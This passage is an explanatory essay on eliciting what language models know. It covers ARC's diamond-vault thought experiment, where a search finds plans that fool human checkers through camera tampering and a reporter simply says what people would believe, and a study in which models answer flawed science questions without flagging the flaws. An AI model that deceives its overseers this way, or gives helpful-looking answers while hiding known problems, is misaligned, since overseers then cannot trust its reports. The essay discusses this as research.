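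In an earlier case, people contributed less to the search and more to the checking. In August 2026, Anthropic described how a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis led Claude to a different new result. Claude's first comments on the result were sceptical, and it recommended that a number theorist validate it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, then worked through the result to understand it, while Claude and a third employee wrote a version for Lean.

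### Before the search and after it

Before the search, neither Claude nor anyone else knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude was able to find one with Alpöge's direction and enough computation, but nobody could have been sure of that until it happened. It is possible to have the ability to find an answer while knowing nothing about what the answer is.

What a model knows after a search depends on where the result is stored. The proof is in Alpöge's files, and the search did not change the model that found it. A new conversation with the same model starts without the proof unless someone supplies the files or trains the model on them. Similarly, once a model has written in its thinking that 83 divides 8,051, it can use that fact for the rest of the conversation, but it has to find the factor again in the next one. A file of checked results that the model consulted before every answer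 would closely resemble Otto's notebook. It would also have the fourth feature, past endorsement, if passing a check counts as endorsement.

### When nobody can check

In all these searches, someone or something could recognize a right answer. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check its reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera would show under each of many plans, then chooses a plan whose video looks good to people. In some plans too complicated for people to follow, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, but the video still looks good, so the search finds plans that fool the people checking them.

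Christiano and colleagues say that the prediction model "knows" about the tampering, since it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show. They offer no formal definition of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgment, on the grounds that every method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. They do list signs that together make a case clear, including these:

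- The question is about something definite in the world, whose effects people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model performs better because of it.

They present these signs as strong evidence, not as necessary conditions. The last sign is a stricter requirement than Gekhman and colleagues use, since their probe only has to find a feature that ranks answers well. Nobody has shown that Gemma uses the feature that ranked Volvo Buses first, so by this standard it is unclear whether Gemma knew who makes the B58. The tampering is a better case because the prediction depends on it.

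The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. But people can train it only on situations they understand, where two very different kinds of reporter, a direct translator and a human simulator, would do equally well. A direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool people. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

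### Asking the right question

Asking a model "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is likely to get more out of it than asking "What happened in the vault?" The model can answer the open question truthfully in many ways without mentioning the theft. To report the theft, it must also retrieve the fact and put it into words, whereas the specific question supplies the words and the model only has to recognize whether they are true. Yes-or-no answers are also useful for training because they are easy to mark right or wrong in situations that people understand.

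The drawback is that the questioner has to propose the possibilities. Someone who asks whether a thief covered the camera, and then whether a thief altered its software, will get two truthful noes if the thief left a glass replica. Christiano and colleagues would instead ask whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. A no is enough to reject the plan, even if nobody has thought of a replica. Narrower questions could then locate the problem, just as asking "below 50?" narrows down the factors of 8,051. This doesn't work with a model that can only recognize complete answers, because it couldn't answer the broader questions that lead to one. It is unclear how far this applies to stored facts, because Davidson and colleagues asked models about whole basketball scores, not whether the home team had scored more than 100 points.

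Christiano and colleagues aim only at "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to people. They set aside facts that people don't know how to ask about. For example, if tiny machines in someone's brain influenced a choice that looked random, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation. They think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, because it could tell people whether they are as safe as they appear. They acknowledge that it would miss subtle manipulation, and they sketch a separate approach for that.

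A bias towards yes can make even well-chosen questions useless. Suppose a model confirms 95 percent of true suspicions and 60 percent of false ones. If a suspicion has a 1 percent chance of being true, a yes raises that chance to only about 1.6 percent. Including suspicions known to be false would reveal the bias, but these have to come from situations that people understand, and the model may behave differently in situations they don't. Models that accept both the old and the new version of an updated fact would also confirm whichever one the questioner proposed.

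### Flaws that models report only when asked

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* measured how much difference it makes to ask a model whether a question is faulty. About 100 students supplied science questions with natural errors, and trained annotators selected those that had no valid answer as written. The collection, FaultyScience, contains more than 15,000 questions, including a test set of 1,000. In one question, the task is to calculate a classifier's F1 score from its accuracy (95 percent), precision (90 percent) and recall (85 percent) on data with equally many positive and negative cases. These figures are inconsistent, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88 percent. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score anyway, but identified the inconsistency when asked whether the question had a problem.

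The table shows how often four models, all from 2024 or earlier, recognized the flaw:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The researchers examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 found the flaw only when asked. In about 35 percent, it went straight to the arithmetic. In about 25 percent, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest, and in about 12 percent it seemed biased toward giving a helpful-looking reply rather than objecting. Unlike the diamond's owner, the questioner here doesn't need a particular suspicion and only has to ask whether anything is wrong.

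The last column probably overstates what the models recognized. Every test question was faulty, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 percent, and the study does not report how often the models objected to sound questions. GPT-4's explanations are better evidence than its yes answers, because several of the quoted explanations identify the mistake.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-72B to first decide whether to diagnose a question or answer it. The training examples were the model's own replies to both kinds of request. Without any hint, it now recognized 67.8 percent of the flaws, up from 10.8, while its score on the sound questions in GPQA stayed at about 34 percent. This suggests that the model already had much of the ability it had seemed to lack. But the training questions were all faulty too, so it may have partly learned to object to questions of this type. Testing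 it on sound questions from the same students would show how much of the improvement came from recognizing flaws.
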